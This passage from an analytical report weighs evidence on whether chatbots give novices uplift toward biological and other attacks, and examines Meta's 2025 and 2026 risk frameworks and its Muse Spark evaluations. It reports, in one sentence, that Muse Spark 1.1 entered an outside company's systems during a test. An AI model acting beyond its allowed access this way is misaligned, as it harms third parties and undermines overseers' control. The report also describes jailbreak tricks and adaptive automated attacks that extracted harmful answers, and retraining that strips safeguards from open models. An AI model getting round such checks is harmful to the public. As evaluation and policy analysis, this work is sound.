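| Cell culture | 64.5% (53.3 to 74.3) | 75.3% (64.6 to 83.6) | +13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) |
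| Molecular cloning | 23.7% (15.5 to 34.4) | 28.6% (19.7 to 39.5) | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 13.2% (7.3 to 22.6) | 13.0% (7.2 to 22.3) | +6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% (4.5 to 17.8) | 18.2% (11.2 to 28.2) | +3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the LLM group did better on most measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely for these models and users.

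This trial partly supports LeCun's view. Most novices failed with or without a chatbot, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work teaches hands-on knowledge better than text does. But some details don't fit his explanation. Cell culture depends heavily on hands-on knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. In molecular cloning, where LLMs didn't help people finish, the models often suggested the wrong materials and DNA sequences. Better models could fix these errors, since they come from wrong information rather than a lack of hands-on knowledge.

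In the trial, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker without these advantages would find the job harder, although a chatbot might also help with the parts the trial left out.

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results more favourable to the chatbot. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a harmless three-day experiment. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four.

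After a second attempt, the totals were four of five and three of five, but the paper's attempt-by-attempt account of the internet group adds up to only two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and said it was too small for significant results. The model they tested is now about two years old. The models in the Massachusetts trial date mostly from the first half of 2025, with GPT-5 added in the trial's last weeks.

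### Test scores and novices at a computer

Models of the same generation did far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. The best model in the original 2025 study outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialisms.

That score is impressive, but it compares a model with experts, and measuring uplift requires comparing novices who have a model with novices who don't. Experts also wrote the questions, so they already contain the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice what matters, describe it, recognise a bad answer, and then do the lab work.

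*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on biology work done at a computer. The novices were given questions and coding tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% and novices with LLMs scored 27.7%. Experts with the internet but no LLM scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

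Across all the tests, LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang's team describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

This is the strongest result against the claim that a chatbot adds little to a search engine. The novices without LLMs had a search engine and plenty of time but still got nearly everything wrong. Safeguards did not seem to hinder participants with LLMs much, as 89.6% gave no sign of having trouble with them.

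The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered most of the written questions, taking turns with and without LLMs. Some participants already had experience of testing language models, and a few found public test questions online. LLMs also did not help on one task, where novices with them scored 53.4% and novices without them 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. An error in the instructions makes that result less reliable, but if their explanation is right, much of a chatbot's value lies in getting a novice to the right material. People who say "It's all on Google" overlook how hard that material can be for a novice to find.

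The laboratory trial and the computer trial used models of about the same age but reached very different results. The simplest explanation is that LLMs help novices a lot with finding and using information, but help them much less with laboratory work. This is consistent with LeCun's point about laboratory work, though his claim that you can get the same from Google looks wrong for the tasks in the computer trial. The laboratory trial was too small to show how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory. In the computer trial, LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, so people may get more out of the same models with practice.

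### Planning studies since 2024

Newer planning studies have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in novices' plans for acquiring biological weapons in trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this result contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also criticize earlier uplift trials as very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

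Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, is much larger. More than 500 people with little relevant training planned fictitious chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet, another had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and a third planned with the internet, then revised its plans with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

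Amazon decided beforehand to count uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed the least uplift of the four, which supports the sceptics' view of the danger they have argued about most. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases, yet people who used the model did not produce materially better plans than people with a search engine. This is another reason not to treat a model's own performance as uplift.

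However, a model had to help with both new plans and revisions to pass the test, so a model with "no material uplift" may still have given some uplift. In the chemical case, for example, the model improved the operational side of revised plans. Amazon did not name the model, so outsiders can't tell how old it is.

After finding the radiological uplift, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer crossed the threshold. Users of open models can undo such measures, so for those models the result before safeguards is more relevant.

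## Meta's risk rules and model tests, 2025 to 2026

Amazon decided how much uplift would count as "material" before it ran its study. Meta needed a similar rule for its own models, and in February its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) set out how it would judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing.

### How the 2025 framework worked

Meta started with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards. It listed six catastrophic outcomes:

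- Cyber 1: AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish.
- Cyber 2: AI finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them.
- Cyber 3: AI runs scams on a scale that causes widespread economic damage.
- Chemical and biological 1: people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
- Chemical and biological 2: highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons comparable to known ones.
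- Chemical and biological 3: highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta described one or more threat scenarios, or ways an attacker could use a model to cause it. In one scenario, small groups without much skill reliably carry out complex laboratory work, which LeCun thinks a chatbot can't teach. Meta then listed the abilities a model would need to help the attacker, such as PhD-level knowledge of the relevant field, and tested for them. If a model had them, Meta would test it further, possibly with uplift studies, before assigning it a risk level.

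A model at moderate risk gave no significant uplift towards any scenario, and Meta could release it. A model at high risk gave significant uplift without making a scenario possible, so Meta would keep it within a core research team and try to reduce the risk to moderate. A model at critical risk would "uniquely enable" a scenario that Meta could not prevent with safeguards, so Meta would stop developing it.

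Under the framework's "net new" criterion, an outcome was included only if the attacker could not already achieve it, at that scale or cost, "with existing tools and resources", which include search engines. The stricter "uniquely enable" test required that the scenario would not happen at all without the model. Zuckerberg's 2024 criterion had been only whether a model facilitates more harm than a quick search.

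### A high bar and few numbers

One objection to these rules is that hardly any model could reach the critical level. Meta's definition required that a scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would meet that definition, because an attacker could use the other.

Meta could still move a model that met the definition back down to high risk. It would look for other obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe, add any it found to the framework as new scenarios, and test the model again. This is reasonable if the obstacles are real, since each scenario covers only part of an attack, but it also let Meta change the test after seeing the result.

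Another objection is that the framework is vague. Meta gave no figure for "significant uplift", saying the science of evaluation was not good enough to provide one, and left the decision to senior managers. The wide intervals in the uplift trials support Meta's explanation, but they don't help outsiders check the decision. The framework's glossary also defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced existing models, so a dangerous Meta model that trailed its rivals might not have counted.

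Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models two months later, in April 2025. In the accompanying model card, it described the chemical and biological tests in general terms, without scores, and reported that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. Meta published some biology scores a year later, when it used Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Maverick scored 26.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly above the 22.2% that experts scored in the novice study by Zhang's team. On this test, a model that anyone could download already matched specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Under the 2025 rules, that result was a reason for further tests but did not prove uplift.

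### The 2026 version

In April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Most of the changes tighten the rules, but Meta also dropped its clearest promise.

| Rule | 2025 | 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Model would "uniquely enable" a scenario | Model could "substantially contribute" to one | Tighter |
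| Baseline for "net new" | Existing tools and resources | The same, without general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| Models covered | Those exceeding the most advanced | Also those likely to exceed Meta's own in a risk area, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Tighter |
| Publication | Model cards and research papers | A risk report for each frontier release | Tighter |
| Cyber 1 | Target has best-practice security | Target has typical security, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Mixed |
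| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser wording |
| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser |

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor" in an outcome. A model can now count as dangerous even if a competitor's model is just as capable.

Meta's new baseline, a world without general-purpose AI, also captures help that builds up across models. Once people have a chatbot, the next one may add only a little, but ten small additions could make an attack much easier without any single model appearing to matter. However, Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use "existing AI models" as well as the internet. It may therefore measure a model's help against a different baseline from the one it uses to choose which disasters to guard against.

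The change at the critical level is smaller than it looks from the labels. The 2025 rules let development resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards, and the 2026 rules let it continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta has also made the critical level easier to reach, because a model now qualifies if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario. Still, the 2025 rules committed Meta to stopping, so it would have had to explain a decision to carry on. Under the 2026 rules, development normally continues as long as Meta judges its own safeguards sufficient.

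Meta also added loss of control, which covers AI that people can no longer reliably test before release or monitor in use. The comparison with a search engine doesn't apply to that risk. Meta still leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its main framework because it considers access to materials a stronger barrier to nuclear weapons than expertise. But radiological planning was the only area where Amazon's study found material uplift three months later.

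The new version names the people responsible for these decisions, chiefly the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, co-founded the data company Scale AI. According to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, Zuckerberg brought him in to rescue Meta's position in the AI race. Wang is therefore responsible both for catching up with competitors and for approving releases.

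### From 2% to 6%

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the change in wording. Suppose 2% of novices complete a dangerous task with a search engine alone, and 6% complete it when they also have a new model. Four in every 100 novices then succeed only because of the model.

Under the 2025 rules, this model would not be rated critical risk, because two novices in 100 succeed without it. Someone reading the "net new" criterion strictly could argue that the outcome doesn't belong in the framework, since a few novices can already achieve it. Whether the model is rated high or moderate risk depends on what "significant uplift" means. Tripling the success rate could count as significant, but 94% of novices still fail with the model's help.

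Under the 2026 rules, the model is a material factor because two-thirds of the successes depend on it, and it would be hard to rate its risk below high. But Meta could still release it if safeguards removed most of the extra help, for example by bringing the success rate back down to 2.5%.

The choice of baseline can also change the result. If existing chatbots already raise novices' success to 5%, an uplift study would find a gain of one percentage point when its control group can use those chatbots and four points when it can't.

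In practice, Meta would struggle to establish the 2% and 6% success rates. A study would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same calculation as for the doubling from 5% to 10%. With groups the size of those in the Massachusetts laboratory trial, researchers would expect one or two successes without the model and four or five with it. A company would probably miss this case if it had to prove uplift before acting, but would not miss it if it had to rule uplift out.

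### What Meta found in its Muse Spark models

Meta was more cautious with Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026, than it had been with Llama 3. It rated Muse Spark high risk because it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological scenario. With Llama 3, it had treated the lack of significant uplift in a study as a sign of low risk.

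Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly twice Maverick's score. Meta also commissioned 44 tasks representing points where real attackers tend to get stuck, and compared Muse Spark with unnamed open-weight models on them. An answer counted as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the available points. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model reached that mark.

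| Tasks | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model | Next open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (15) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Biological (16) | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Operational (13) | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark with most of its safety training left out and gave the models no tools, so it regards these results as a lower limit. But the scores are rough, because experts disagreed about how to design and mark the tasks, and the strongest open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own. Meta also reports Muse Spark's biological result as 53% in its text, but as 8 of 16, or 50%, in its chart. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the answers and agreed that those answers could lower barriers for attackers.

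None of these tests included a comparison with a search engine, so the high rating doesn't directly contradict LeCun's claim. But it shows that Meta no longer treated that claim as a safe assumption.

The comparison with open-weight models can support either side. Supporters of releasing Meta's weights could say that attackers could already download a model about as useful, at least for biology. Opponents could reply that if every company measures its model against the last one released, the danger can keep growing without any company being responsible for it.

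Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower, but that rating changed with the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July 2026, shows that the new version scored 92.9% on the first attempt at Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, up from 65.4% for Muse Spark. It also reproduced 59.0% of a large set of known flaws in real open-source software, up from 43.5%.

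Muse Spark 1.1 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. With a two-hour limit, it succeeded in 5 of 869 cases, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed one of ten simulated attacks on whole networks, and only once in 20 attempts. These results suggest the model is well behind the leaders, and Meta called its high rating conservative. The chemical and biological rating also stayed at high, with a virology score of 52.0%. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) had earlier given a version that reasons for longer the same ratings as the original model.

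### Safeguards on a hosted model

Meta released all three models because it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Its assistant Meta AI, which runs on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, a test of 501 biology prompts. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7%, and 96.8% when testers added standard tricks for getting around refusals. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused 21.2% and 13.3%.

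Meta's results were far above the example minimums in its framework, which were 80% for plain requests and 40% under attack. Those minimums are low, since someone whose request fails can try again. Attackers can also adapt their requests to the answers they get. When Meta tested this on Muse Spark 1.1 with 254 severe hacking requests, an automated attacker got harmful answers to 3.9% of them, or about ten. Meta concedes that such adaptive attacks remain an unsolved problem.

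A host can tolerate some failures because it can also watch for users who keep trying and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. Meta can do this only when requests pass through its servers.

For this reason, the moderate rating does not carry over to an open release. Meta left malicious retraining out of its tests of the original Muse Spark because it assumed that users would not have the weights. For an open model, its 2026 framework also requires Meta to consider attackers who can retrain the model, and to train it further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become.

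Refusing customers' requests doesn't prevent accidents during tests either. In July 2026, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1's loss-of-control risk moderate or lower. In August, the model entered an outside company's systems during a test. LeCun's answer to the Hugging Face hack was better containment, which applies here too.

### Closed weights, then open ones

At its launch, Muse Spark was even more restricted than rivals' paid models, according to Fortune (2026). It ran in Meta's products, and only selected partners could connect to it directly. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

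Wang later told Bloomberg that Meta kept the weights private because the model "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk", as quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. This fits the high rating in Meta's report, but it contrasts with what Meta's chief executive had told senators, which was that such information was already on the internet. Meta may also have had commercial motives, since a company trying to catch up has less reason to give its best model to competitors. Still, Wang's explanation put Meta close to Anthropic's view of open weights.

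Meta continued to support open models. Wang signed a letter on bioweapons in June 2026, and Meta signed one on open weights in July. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). The model was small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would open that model too (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

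On October 15 Meta openly released a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, built for coding and for working as an agent, that can run on a high-end desktop computer. Meta had kept its large new models closed for about six months.

The October release of Muse Spark Open is a harder test of the 2026 framework than any hosted model was, because Meta can't rely on the filters and monitoring that lowered the ratings of Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1. To justify a moderate rating, Meta needs evidence that the model would not substantially contribute to an attack even after a capable attacker had retrained it.
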